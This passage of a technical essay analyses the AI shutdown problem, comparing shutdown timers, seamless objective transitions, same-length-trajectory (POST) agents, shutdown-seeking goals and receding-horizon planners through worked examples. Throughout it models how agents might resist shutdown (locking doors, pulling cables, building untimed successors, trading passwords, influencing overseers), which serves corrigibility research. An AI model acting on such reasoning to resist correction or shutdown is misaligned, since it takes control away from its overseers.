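Q(t, s, a) = r(t, s, a) + the expected value of the best Q(t + 1, s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and a′ ranges over the actions available there. After the last step, Q is 0, so the learner can find all the earlier values by backward induction. In the more familiar version for an endless future, t does not appear, and a discount factor γ multiplies the second term.

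Suppose the lid machine earns 1 unit for each step it runs. Shutting down takes one step, during which it earns nothing. At step 10, it gets −1,000 if it is on and 0 if it is off.

| Step | Value of running | Value of shutting down | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 − 1,000 = −999 | 0 | Shut down |
| 8 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 | Run |
| 7 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 | Run |
| 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 | Run |
| … | … | … | … |
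| 0 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 0 | Run |

The machine stamps nine lids and switches itself off at step 9. Permanent shutdown at an earlier step k would still deprive it of 9 − k units.

The machine's situation is the same at step 3 as at step 9 ("on, with steel in the press"), but the right action is different, so a learner must receive the time as part of its input. Without a clock or a memory, the best the machine can do is shut down with the same probability at every step. That probability is about 60%, because any long run risks the penalty. The machine then stamps fewer than one lid on average, and its value falls from 9 units to about 0.56.

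### A timer compared with a button

Yudkowsky describes the usual form of the shutdown problem as combining two objectives, an ordinary one and one for shutting down. A switch determines which objective the agent pursues, and the agent must have no incentive to press the switch or to prevent anyone from pressing it. Removing both incentives is difficult because the agent gains by preventing a press if the payoff for shutting down is too small, and by provoking one if it is too large.

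Soares and colleagues note that in their simplest model both incentives disappear if the payoff after a press equals the best the agent could have achieved without one. For the lid machine, that is 9 units. But the designer would have to know that figure and update it as the machine found better ways to stamp lids.

With a timer, the switch from one objective to the other happens at step 10 whatever the machine does. No operator makes a decision that the machine could influence, so it has no reason to try to make the switch more or less likely, however large the penalty.

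Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event *unriggable* if nothing in the agent's policy can affect its probability. Their example of a riggable event involves a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to people old enough to drink and later works at the bar. It earns 1 unit for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without. It also loses 1 if a human finds that it misjudged someone's age, but humans check only 1% of people. The robot earns about 0.50 units per person if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone. A shutdown button resembles the wristband because the agent may be able to affect whether anyone presses it. The arrival of step 10 is unriggable as long as the agent cannot interfere with the clock.

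An engineer can also put a timer outside the objective. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that stops automatically after a set number of steps, in case its overseers can no longer act. The agent plans using a model of the world that leaves out the stopping mechanism. In this model it can keep running after the time limit and after someone presses its stop button, so it has no direct incentive to interfere with either. It may still have an indirect incentive. For example, an agent that plans to threaten people into helping it may predict that the threats will work better if it first blocks access to the button.

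Machines with the two kinds of timer behave differently as the limit approaches. Suppose an order takes 15 steps and earns 50 units on completion. A machine with an external 10-step timer starts the order, because it plans as if it can finish, and the timer stops it two-thirds of the way through. A machine with the limit in its objective does not start. It also makes sure it is off on time, whereas the other machine depends entirely on the external timer.

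### Bounded optimization or corrigibility?

One objection is that a shutdown timer does not make an agent accept correction. Nothing the operator does while the agent is running affects its objective. If someone tries to stop the lid machine at step 2, it stands to lose 7 units and may resist. The operator gets control back only when the machine has finished. On this view the timer is a form of bounded optimization, which stops an agent from optimizing forever.

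davidad largely agrees. He calls the result a very limited kind of corrigibility and accepts that "bounded optimization" may be the better label, because the agent takes no input from an operator after deployment. He still considers it a straightforward positive result that deserves to be better known.

The objection is right about the definitions. Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to tolerate being stopped early and to build only successors that obey shutdown commands, and an agent with a timer need not do either. Nayebi proves that no single reward function, summed with discounting, can satisfy all their conditions across a class of environments in which the agent can, among other things, switch itself off or tamper with its own rewards. The timer does not contradict this result because it provides much less than those conditions require.

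A deadline does provide some of the benefits people want from corrigibility. Someone who discovers a mistake in the lid machine's reward function can correct it after step 10, when the machine's incentives favor being off. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much damage the machine can do in ten steps. Similarly, davidad says explicitly that the timer lets people change course only if the rest of the specification is good enough to ensure that most of them are still physically and mentally intact when time runs out.

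Conitzer proposes a design in which the AI's capability, rather than a clock, triggers shutdown. The AI's primary goal is to be off, and it does the useful task only if it cannot achieve that. The designers make the off-switch easy to reach for an AI with dangerous abilities, for example by making a single visit to a certain website enough to give it access. A system that unexpectedly gains access to the web should then switch itself off at once. A system with only a shutdown timer gains nothing by stopping early and would continue its task until the time limit. However, a timer does not require its designers to anticipate which abilities will be dangerous.

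### Seamless transition

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe *seamless transition*, a method for switching an agent from one objective to another at a set time. It resembles a shutdown timer but solves a different problem. The agent should pursue its original objective R until time t, making long-term plans as if R would continue, and then switch to a new objective R′.

The agent receives a one-off *corrective reward* just after time t. It equals the value the agent could have expected under R if there had been no change, minus the value it now expects under R′. Before the change, the value of R′ cancels out, so the agent does best by maximizing R over its full original horizon. After the change, the corrective reward can no longer affect any decision, so the agent maximizes R′. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent's policy is optimal for R up to time t and optimal for R′ afterwards.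 In the concert example, the correction cancels the profit from the extra wristbands. The robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and then serves anyone who has one.

Suppose one lid machine has a 10-step shutdown timer, and another has an objective that counts lids until step 30, with a seamless transition to a shutdown objective at step 10. At step 8, each can either stamp a lid for 1 unit or oil its press, which would earn 20 extra units between steps 10 and 29. The machine with the timer stamps the lid because it gives no weight to lids after step 9. The other machine oils its press because the corrective reward credits it with the extra lids, even though it will never stamp them.

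The same difference affects how much each machine would lose from interruption. If permanently shut down at step 5, the machine with the timer would lose 4 units, while the seamless-transition machine would lose 25, one for each step from 5 to 29. The seamless-transition machine therefore has as much reason to protect itself as a machine with no change ahead of it. Seamless transition removes the incentive to prevent or exploit the change of objective, but it does not reduce what the machine would lose if shut down before the change. davidad draws this distinction and describes his own problem as the technically easier one.

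Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that their method has a weakness, because an agent would not expect to gain or lose anything by deleting the corrective reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of R′, which would give the agent a small reason to keep the correction. The machine with the timer already has a reason to keep its penalty, because without it a later self would keep stamping and lose 1,000 units under the machine's present objective.

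### Tasks that fit inside the limit

A timer makes the agent useful only for tasks it can finish in time. A machine with a 10-step timer will not start an order that yields 50 units after 12 steps of work. Raising the limit to 20 steps solves this but more than doubles what the machine would lose if someone shut it down at step 0. Even without the order, that loss rises from 9 units to 19.

A long job can sometimes be split into several short ones. A 30-step order might become four runs, each with its own timer and reward. Someone then has to decide how much to reward a quarter-finished order. The machine has no reason to leave its work in a state that helps the next run, except to the extent that the reward accounts for this. For large projects, setting these rewards may require much of the judgment that people hoped to delegate. davidad himself says a timer cannot be applied directly to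 a task as ambitious as saving the world, because any abilities and time limit sufficient for that would also be sufficient to take over the world.

Another proposal, from Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to train agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent does not prefer a longer run to a shorter one, and so lacks a common reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad objects that this has a high "safety tax", or loss of performance in exchange for safety. In his example, an agent collecting coins has two steps, but can add three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both available coins. Researchers who trained agents on Thornley's principle rewarded them for making each length equally likely, so an ideal agent of this kind would press the button only half the time, even if the extra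 steps offered a thousand coins.

The timer reduces the agent's usefulness in a different way. Within its time limit, the agent takes every opportunity its objective rewards, but it does nothing for the sake of rewards that come later. This makes it best suited to short, well-defined jobs within a larger system. davidad has sketched such a system, in which the main agents run for a few days at a time and delegate most of the work to narrower agents with much tighter limits. When a main agent's time runs out, human operators decide whether to deploy it again.

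## What a deadline does not prevent

A deadline removes an agent's reasons to prepare for the time after it. Before the deadline, the agent may still resist shutdown or do things that cause harm later.

### Resistance before the deadline

davidad gives the example of a robot that folds laundry for 10 minutes and then switches off. If taking over the world needs at least a day, the robot has no reason to begin. But if it could secure itself against shutdown in 2 minutes, that might be worth doing once it put the risk of early shutdown above 20%.

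To see where the 20% comes from, suppose the robot folds one shirt a minute, and the shirts count only if it is still running at the end to put them away. Let q be the probability that someone shuts it down before then. If it folds for the whole 10 minutes, it can expect 10 × (1 − q) shirts. If it spends the first 2 minutes locking the laundry-room door, and nobody can then get in, it is sure of 8. Locking the door is better when

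8 > 10 × (1 − q), which means q > 0.2.

The threshold is higher if each shirt counts as soon as the robot folds it and a shutdown is equally likely at any moment. On average, the robot then loses only half its shirts to a shutdown, and the shutdown may come before it has locked the door. Locking the door is therefore worthwhile only if q is above about 59%.

In the simpler version, a precaution that takes s minutes out of n is worthwhile when the risk q exceeds s/n. The same 2-minute lock is worthwhile at a risk above 3.3% for a robot that works for an hour, and above 0.14% for one that works for a day. For an agent with no time limit, the threshold can fall almost to zero. davidad uses this difference to answer the objection. The laundry robot may resist shutdown, but only if the risk is substantial and the precaution is quick, whereas an agent with an endless future might seize control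 to remove a tiny risk.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) doubt that designers can always find a time limit long enough for the agent to be capable and short enough for it to be safe. Such a limit probably exists for laundry, but an agent given months for a research project would have plenty of time to secure itself against interruption.

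### Damage after the deadline

Suppose the lid machine has 10 steps and can stamp one extra lid by running its press without coolant, which will make the press seize up at step 11. The machine gains 1 unit and its owner loses a press. The machine would take this shortcut even if it gained only a hundredth of a lid, because nothing after step 10 counts toward its reward.

A machine with a longer horizon would look after the press because it would need it later, but it would not necessarily look after anything else. If the coolant poisons a river and the river has no effect on lids, neither machine has a reason to prevent this. A deadline therefore removes only the care an agent takes of things it would need later, such as its tools, its premises and the goodwill of the people it works with.

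The designer can restore some of this care by inspecting the press at step 10 and deducting units for damage. But an inspection only covers damage that the designer thought of and that is visible by then, and it gives the machine a reason to hide damage. A more general remedy is to reward the agent for changing its surroundings as little as possible, or for keeping its changes reversible. Conitzer discusses research on both ideas as a complement to shutdown goals, and it would complement deadlines too. But nobody yet knows how to specify "as little as possible" precisely enough for a capable system.

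### Doubt about the time and the task

In Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. A deadline wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the broomstick gets a reward of 1 if the cauldron is full by 1 pm and 0 otherwise. By 12:30 the cauldron looks full, but the broomstick's camera might be faulty, so it is only 95% sure. If each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt, the next one raises the probability to 97.5%. The broomstick keeps pouring because the probability never reaches 100% and spilling water doesn't reduce its reward.

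In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson call this behaviour "entrenchment". It arises when an agent maximizes expected utility, never rules anything out completely, and has a goal it cannot overshoot, such as making *at least* a thousand paperclips. They suggest that goals with a date attached may be particularly resistant to entrenchment, because there is nothing left to secure after the date, but that an agent unsure of the time may still entrench. For example, a broomstick whose clock reads 1:05 pm still has a reason to pour if it thinks there is a 1% chance that the clock is fast.

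An agent with a shutdown timer may also doubt that it will really be off, which gives it a reason to leave a backup behind, such as a second machine that cuts its power. davidad expects that a moderate penalty would not justify such precautions, which is reasonable while the agent is busy. But a lid machine that runs out of steel at step 6 can't make more lids in its remaining steps, so it can build a backup without reducing its output.

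The usual reply is *satisficing*, which means accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Mickey could ask for a plan with at least a 95% chance of leaving the cauldron at least 90% full. The broomstick could then stop pouring once it met that standard.

Satisficing removes the pressure to continue, but it doesn't rule out excess. Flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron, so it meets the standard, as does building a machine that floods the whole valley. The designer needs a further rule for choosing among acceptable plans, perhaps "use the least energy". Every part of the system also has to satisfice. If one routine inside the broomstick is designed to free as much memory as possible, the broomstick contains an unlimited task even though its overall task is limited.

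Another option is to penalize effort. If the penalty is 0.001 units per bucket, the broomstick pours five more buckets and stops, because a sixth would raise the probability by only 0.08 percentage points, which is worth less than the penalty. This works as long as the penalty reflects the harm the water does.

### Successors with no time limit

An agent may build other agents to help with its work. If the lid machine builds a helper, its objective covers what the helper does up to step 10 and nothing afterwards. The machine therefore has no reason to give the helper a time limit, and it has a reason to leave one out if doing so saves any effort. Even an exact copy of the machine may run past step 10. If the copy's timer starts when the copy is switched on, a copy made at step 8 runs until step 18.

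Goldstein and Robinson think that people worry too much about successor agents. An agent that builds another agent faces the same difficulty as a human developer, since the new agent may learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in an undesirable way. The first agent therefore has a reason to build something safe. Thornley similarly argues that an agent trained under his proposal can get help most easily by copying itself, and that the copies inherit its attitude to shutdown. Making a capable agent with a different attitude would probably require a training process, which people could watch for.

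The first argument is weaker for an agent with a deadline. Such an agent wants a helper that behaves well until step 10. A helper that turns against everyone at step 11 serves the agent just as well, and slightly better if it takes fewer resources to build. Thornley's suggestion of watching for new training runs still applies, because it doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

### Trade and imitation

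The laundry robot may also meet agents that care about the distant future. One of them might offer to fold five shirts now in exchange for the password to the building. The robot gains five shirts, and nothing the other agent does with the password next month counts against it. The robot might even build a long-lived AI to gather resources to trade for help with the laundry.

A chain of short-lived agents might produce the same result without any long-term planner. Suppose a new robot starts every 5 minutes and each runs for 10. The first robot has a stolen password that will become useful in half an hour, after that robot has shut off. The second robot will outlast the first by 5 minutes, so it may fold shirts for the first in exchange for the password and later trade it to the third. Each robot makes the trade because it expects to find another robot that wants the password. The password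 eventually reaches a robot that can use it, although no robot looked more than 10 minutes ahead. Nobody has proved that this would happen, and it depends on the robots being able to find each other, agree on terms and predict what later robots will offer, but it is a possibility to guard against.

Imitation can lead more directly to long-term behavior. An objective may reward an agent, minute by minute, for doing what a human would do, and people make plans that last for years, such as saving money, making useful friends and trying to keep their jobs. An agent that copies them accurately will take the first steps of such plans, even if its own objective ends in 10 minutes.

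davidad accepts both problems and does not claim that a timer solves them. His reply is that these incentives come from the task or the environment. A time limit avoids adding the further incentives that an endless future would create, but it cannot cancel a reward that the agent gets today for serving someone's long-term plans. Operators have to deal with that in other ways, for example by controlling whom the agent can trade with.

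### Preferences between runs of equal length

Thornley addresses the first gap, resistance before the deadline, by proposing agents that satisfy a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A *trajectory* is one possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

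Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. This differs from rating X and Y as exactly equal, because a small improvement to one of two equal options would make the agent always choose it. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. For a POST agent, no improvement, however large, can create a preference between a short life and a long one.

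Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. In the real world, he says, every action leaves some probability of each possible length of life, and resisting only changes those probabilities. He argues that a competent agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone with no preference between flavours wouldn't bribe the person spinning a wheel to choose one.

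In his main example, an agent can allow shutdown or give up 1 unit to make it less likely.

| Action | Total if it ends after step 1 | Total if it ends after step 2 | Chance of reaching step 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists because resisting is worth 1.8 and allowing shutdown is worth only 1.2. A POST agent compares the totals for each length separately. It allows shutdown because doing so is better by 1 unit at both lengths.

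When neither action is better for every length, the agent needs another rule. Thornley proves that POST, together with several standard conditions on rational choice, leads to *Neutrality+*. Write u(X | l) for the expected utility of action X if the agent's life has length l. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

the sum of u(X | l) over all possible lengths > the sum of u(Y | l) over all possible lengths.

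The sum leaves out the probabilities of the different lengths, so the agent behaves as if it could not affect when it will be shut down. It can still invest. Suppose it can earn $1 at step 1 or $3 at step 2. Adding its total earnings if shut down after step 1 to its total if shut down after step 2 gives 1 + 1 = 2 for taking the dollar and 0 + 3 = 3 for waiting, so it waits.

This closes the gap in the laundry robot example. If someone shuts the robot down early, it earns nothing whether or not it locked the door. If nobody does, it earns 10 by folding and 8 by locking the door first. A POST robot therefore folds, however high the risk of shutdown, as long as it thinks some small risk would remain with the door locked. With only a deadline, the robot would lock the door at any risk above 20%. A designer could also use both, so that the deadline limits what the agent plans for and POST removes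 its reason to resist shutdown before then.

### Objections to same-length preferences

Thornley discusses several ways a POST agent could go wrong. It might block its shutdown button by accident, for instance by building a paperclip factory on top of it, so he recommends having several independent ways to shut it down. It might also treat surviving after it resists as evidence of its own power. If the agent in the table expects to make 10 units at step 2 after resisting successfully, the sums become 4 for allowing and 10 for resisting. Thornley replies that it would then resist with as little effort as possible, since surviving after a weak attempt is even stronger evidence of power. In his example, the weak attempt raises its chance of reaching step 2 from 10% to just 10.01%. This is reassuring only if the safeguards can defeat weak attempts.

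A POST agent is also reckless about its own shutdown. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 at the next step if it is still running. Stealing gives it a 99% chance of being shut down first, compared with 1% for honest work. The expected total is about $3 for stealing and $100 for working, but the agent steals because it compares only lives of the same length, and stealing earns $1 more in each. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing, because it won't resist. That is better than an agent that steals and resists, but it helps little if the first reckless act does irreversible damage.

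Thorstad compares the POST agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay. The dodger forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail. Thornley describes a similar case in which a shady character demands $10 to protect a parked car. Refusing is a mistake because the owner would rather pay and keep the windscreen than save $10 and lose it. A POST agent doesn't prefer a longer life to a shorter one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge of irrationality but not Thorstad's complaint about performance, because the agent's users may well prefer the longer life. The loss in performance is smaller than it first appears, since Thornley counts only a specific shutdown signal as the end of a trajectory. A POST robot still has reason to look before crossing the road, because being hit by a car would leave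 it with less reward in a life of the same length.

### Training for same-length preferences

In a study published in December 2025, Thornley and colleagues tested whether training could produce these preferences. Their agents moved around a small grid collecting coins. Each run lasted 4 steps, or 8 if the agent pressed a button that delayed shutdown. Agents could reach the most valuable coin only in the longer runs.

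The researchers grouped the runs into series of 64 and reduced the reward for any length that the agent had already chosen too often in the series. With two possible lengths, they multiplied the coin's reward by 0.9 raised to the power N − (i − 1)/2, where N is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length in the series and i is the number of the current run. After ten runs, seven long and three short, the multiplier is 0.81 for another long run and 1.23 for a short one. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

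They measured *neutrality*, which is 1 when the agent chooses each of the two lengths half the time and 0 when it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then applied the method to neural networks and a small language model, testing them on grids and prompts not used in training.

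| Agent and test | Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, same grid | Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Simple agent, same grid | Same-length | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Neural network (PPO), new grids | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Neural network (PPO), new grids | Same-length | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Language model, new prompts | Ordinary | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Language model, new prompts | Same-length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

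The method clearly teaches agents to vary the length of their runs, and it carries over to new cases. The usefulness scores are not an answer to Thorstad's objection, because they leave out the coins that an agent misses by choosing a shorter run.

Cullen and colleagues also gave the language model 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer offered a higher expected reward, but leaving the overseer alone offered more reward for any given length of run. The model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after same-length training. That is a large drop, but an agent that followed Neutrality+ would never have done it. A rate near one half looks more like random choice, which the training rewarded. The step from POST to Neutrality+ is the part of Thornley's argument that most needs testing, and Cullen and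 colleagues plan to test it next.

### Shutdown as the goal

A different approach is to make shutdown the agent's best outcome. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early model, from 2016, in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. If the lid machine lost 1 unit for each of its 10 steps, its stake at the start would be −10, and it would gain from an interruption that turned it off. But an optimal agent of this kind shuts down as soon as it can, without doing any work.

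Goldstein and Robinson would get a shutdown-seeking AI to do useful work by putting shutdown out of its reach. For example, the developers could lock the off-switch in a safe and open the safe once the AI has finished a task. If they worry that the AI might learn to hack, they can use a lock that can be hacked, so that an AI that acquires the skill should use it to switch itself off. Conitzer's version, in which the useful task is a fallback for an AI that cannot reach its switch, relies on the same kind of tripwire.

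Unlike a deadline, a goal of being shut down gives an agent no incentive to resist shutdown at any time. It also helps with the agent's doubt about whether it has succeeded. An agent that wants a full cauldron can keep checking it after filling it, but an agent that wants to be off can do nothing more once it is off. It would have to take any extreme precautions beforehand, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that trying to disempower people is a riskier way to get shut down than pressing the switch.

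The main objection is that an AI may find it easier to alarm its operators than to finish its work. Goldstein and Robinson reply that if it manipulates people into shutting it down, the only result is that it shuts down. Thornley and colleagues are less confident, since an AI could behave badly on purpose to provoke a shutdown, or do serious harm to make sure nobody ever turns it back on. The reply works if the AI only pleads or nags, but not if it finds that causing real damage is the quickest way to get a response. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using such AIs only during development, which would limit the damage but leave deployed systems without the tripwire.

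An agent that wants to be off may still resist other interruptions. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that it may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. If it seeks only a temporary shutdown, it may first set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off.

Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the tripwire to keep dangerous AI from ever being built:

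- For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to reach the switch.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI presses the switch immediately.
- The developers then stop.

He calls these assumptions strong. The second fails if abilities improve in large jumps, and the third fails if training produces an AI that only appears to have the intended goal. The fourth depends on people, who may have come to rely on the AI by the time it reaches the switch and may be tempted to turn it back on behind a stronger barrier. Each time they do, the AI will need to be more capable before it can shut itself off.

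## Planning a constant distance ahead

Deadlines, timers and tripwires all require a designer to decide in advance how an agent's run should end. Many working systems instead plan a constant number of steps ahead, act, and plan again from their new state, with no built-in end.

### The receding-horizon loop

Engineers call this method *model predictive control*. It repeats four operations:

1. Observe the present situation.
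2. Use a model to search for the best sequence of actions over the next H steps.
3. Carry out the first action in that sequence.
4. Discard the rest of the plan and return to the beginning.

Discarding the plan lets the system recover from errors. If a gripper slips, the next plan starts from where the gripper actually is.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes this loop running on real robot arms. The goal is a photograph of the finished scene, and a *world model*, a neural network, predicts how the arm's movements will change the scene. The planner draws random action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and keeps those that end closest to the goal. It then draws new sequences that resemble the best ones. After several rounds it executes one action and starts again. In three reaching tests, the arm came within 4 cm of its target. To make it pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, the researchers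 had to supply two intermediate photographs as well as the final one.

According to *Beyond the Next Step* (2026), researchers evaluate most recent world models of this type inside such a loop. The horizons are short. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) uses 5 to 25 steps, depending on the task. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) found that planning one step ahead is enough to move an arm to a given position, but not to get around a kitchen appliance in the way, because the arm must first move off the direct line to its goal. Performance on the obstacle task improved predictably with training compute only after they trained the models on sharper images and to predict ten steps in a row instead of two.

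Horizons stay short mainly because prediction is hard. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on planning error that grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps planned. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, which is one reason *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) combines a coarse long-range plan with a detailed short-range one. None of the designers of these systems chose a short horizon to make the robot easier to switch off, and they have good reasons to lengthen it as their models improve.

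### Adding an estimate of later value

A planner can take account of rewards beyond step H without searching that far. It adds an estimate of how much the situation at the end of the plan is worth. *MODIP* (2026) scores a plan this way:

r(0) + γ × r(1) + … + γ^(H−1) × r(H−1) + γ^H × V(final situation),

where r(i) is the reward predicted i steps from now and V is a learned estimate of all the discounted reward that follows.

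If V is accurate, the last term replaces exactly what the search left out. With γ = 0.95, the lid machine's future is still worth 20 units, however far the machine searches:

| Steps searched | Value from the search | Value from the estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 19.00 | 20 |
| 5 | 4.52 | 15.48 | 20 |
| 20 | 12.83 | 7.17 | 20 |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that TD-MPC2, a planner of this kind, uses its estimate of later rewards to account for them without long, error-prone predictions. A short search is therefore weak evidence that an agent has little to lose from being shut down. The five-step machine would lose 4.52 units without the estimate but 20 with it, as much as an agent that searched the whole future. The estimate may also be wrong about shutdown itself, especially if nobody switched the machine off while it was learning.

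### An agent that always waits one more step

A planner with no such estimate can behave very badly. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent may stop once, for a reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. It earns nothing while it waits or after it stops. With H = 2, the agent counts only rewards from the present step and the next.

| Step | Stop now | Wait, then stop | Choice |
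|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | Wait |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | Wait |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | Wait |
| t | t/(t + 1) | (t + 1)/(t + 2) | Wait |

At step 1, the agent intends to stop at step 2. When step 2 arrives, step 3 has entered its planning window, and stopping at step 3 looks better. This repeats at every step, so the agent never stops and earns nothing.

Looking further ahead doesn't help. With H = 100, the agent always plans to stop 99 steps later, so it never stops. With H = 1, it does better because it considers only the 1/2 available immediately and takes it. An agent with a fixed deadline that counts steps only up to 99 waits until step 99 and collects 99/100. An agent with geometric discounting at γ = 0.95 stops at step 4 and collects 4/5, because the next improvement is too small to justify the delay.

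The rolling planner predicts the rewards accurately, but it wrongly expects its later selves to carry out a plan that they will reject. For this reason, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* calls time inconsistency an artifact of bad planning.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar delay in a simulated agent whose weights on future rewards fall steeply at first and then more gradually. The agent could take 4 units immediately or spend six steps getting to a reward of 1,000. At one of the eleven settings tested, it planned at every step to take the 4 units first and then set off for the 1,000. Over 200 steps it collected 792 units, while a patient agent collected 33,000.

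The robot planners described above could in principle delay too, because they score only the predicted scene at the end of the window. If the goal is three steps away and the window is ten steps long, a plan that waits seven steps before moving scores as well as one that starts moving immediately. In practice, the arm in *V-JEPA 2* moved closer to its target throughout the reaching tests. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth seldom show serious inconsistency, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

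### How deep a search needs to be

The earlier reassurance that a deep enough search does little harm rests on a bound that Lattimore and Hutter prove. Suppose that the full objective puts weight d(i) on step i, counting from 1, that the weights have a finite sum, and that every reward lies between 0 and 1. An agent that looks only N steps ahead may keep changing its plan. Measured by the weights it had at step 1, cut off after N steps, the loss from doing so is at most

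d(N) + d(N + 1) + … + d(2N − 2).

The sum contains only weights from around the cut-off and beyond, so it shrinks towards zero as N grows. With γ = 0.95 and a weight of 1 on the first step, the figures are:

| Steps counted, N | Most the agent could earn in them | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 0.12 |

The agent also misses opportunities that lie entirely beyond the cut-off. For N = 100 these are worth at most another 0.12 units, so the total loss stays below 0.25. At N = 5 the bound is nearly useless, although the actual loss may be much smaller. In the stopping example, a two-step planner with γ = 0.95 stops at step 4, as does the agent with an unlimited horizon.

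The reassurance doesn't apply to a rolling horizon that weights every step in the window equally. Those weights come from cutting off an objective that counts every future step fully, and that objective's weights have no finite sum. The formula then gives a limit of N − 1, which grows with the horizon.

A planner that searches far enough ahead scores almost as well on the objective as the full agent would, which has both benefits and risks for operators. If the full agent would gain a lot by disabling its off-switch, the planner can come close to its score only by doing the same or by finding another plan that scores nearly as well.

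### Seeing a shutdown too late

A short window affects interruption most clearly when resistance needs preparation. Suppose the lid machine stamps one lid per step and its owner will shut it down permanently at the start of step 50. Preventing the shutdown takes 10 steps, during which the machine stamps nothing, so it has to begin by step 40.

With H = 5, the machine at step 40 counts only steps 40 to 44, and nothing in that window gives it a reason to stop stamping. The window first includes step 50 at step 46, when four steps are left for a job that takes ten, so the machine keeps stamping lids until the owner switches it off.

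A machine whose objective ends at step 100 prevents the shutdown in time. At step 40, it can either stamp 10 more lids before it is shut down, or spend 10 steps preventing the shutdown and then stamp 50 lids from step 50 to step 99.

The rolling machine tries to prevent the shutdown only if that would save more lids within its horizon than it would sacrifice. With H = 15, the shutdown is within the horizon at step 40, but prevention would sacrifice 10 lids and save only the five that fall between the shutdown and the end of the horizon. In general, if prevention takes L steps and halts production meanwhile, the machine starts only when H is greater than 2L, which is 20 steps here. If it can prepare without slowing its work, a horizon just longer than L is enough.

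The protection disappears if the machine can resist quickly. Suppose it can stop the shutdown in one step by pulling out a cable. At step 49, the H = 5 machine would give up one lid to save four, so it pulls out the cable. As the earlier formula rH implies, the machine would lose the same amount from an immediate permanent shutdown at every step. The short window affects only how early it starts acting to avoid that loss.

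A short look-ahead also stops protecting against shutdown prevention if the planner adds an estimate of later value at the end of its search. With γ = 0.95, stamping until the shutdown is worth 8.0 units at step 40, and preventing the shutdown is worth 12.0. A five-step planner would therefore start its preparations on time if its estimate correctly gave a higher value to being halfway through them. An operator relying on short look-ahead has to check both how many steps the planner searches and whether it adds such an estimate.

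### Putting off protection

A rolling planner may also see the benefit of securing itself and still never do it. Lattimore and Hutter don't discuss interruption, but their stopping example extends to it easily. Suppose that the lid machine is paid for its lids only when it locks them in a vault, and that locking the vault also puts its off-switch out of the owner's reach. It can lock the vault only once and earns nothing afterwards. Locking it at step t earns t/(t + 1) units, since a larger stock fetches a slightly better price. With H = 2, the machine always plans to lock the vault at the next step, because waiting one step earns more, so the switch stays within the owner's reach indefinitely.

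The delay is endless if, at every step, some plan to secure the machine later in the window scores higher than securing it now or not at all. An operator should be wary of relying on this, because the machine locks the vault immediately if the price is about to fall.

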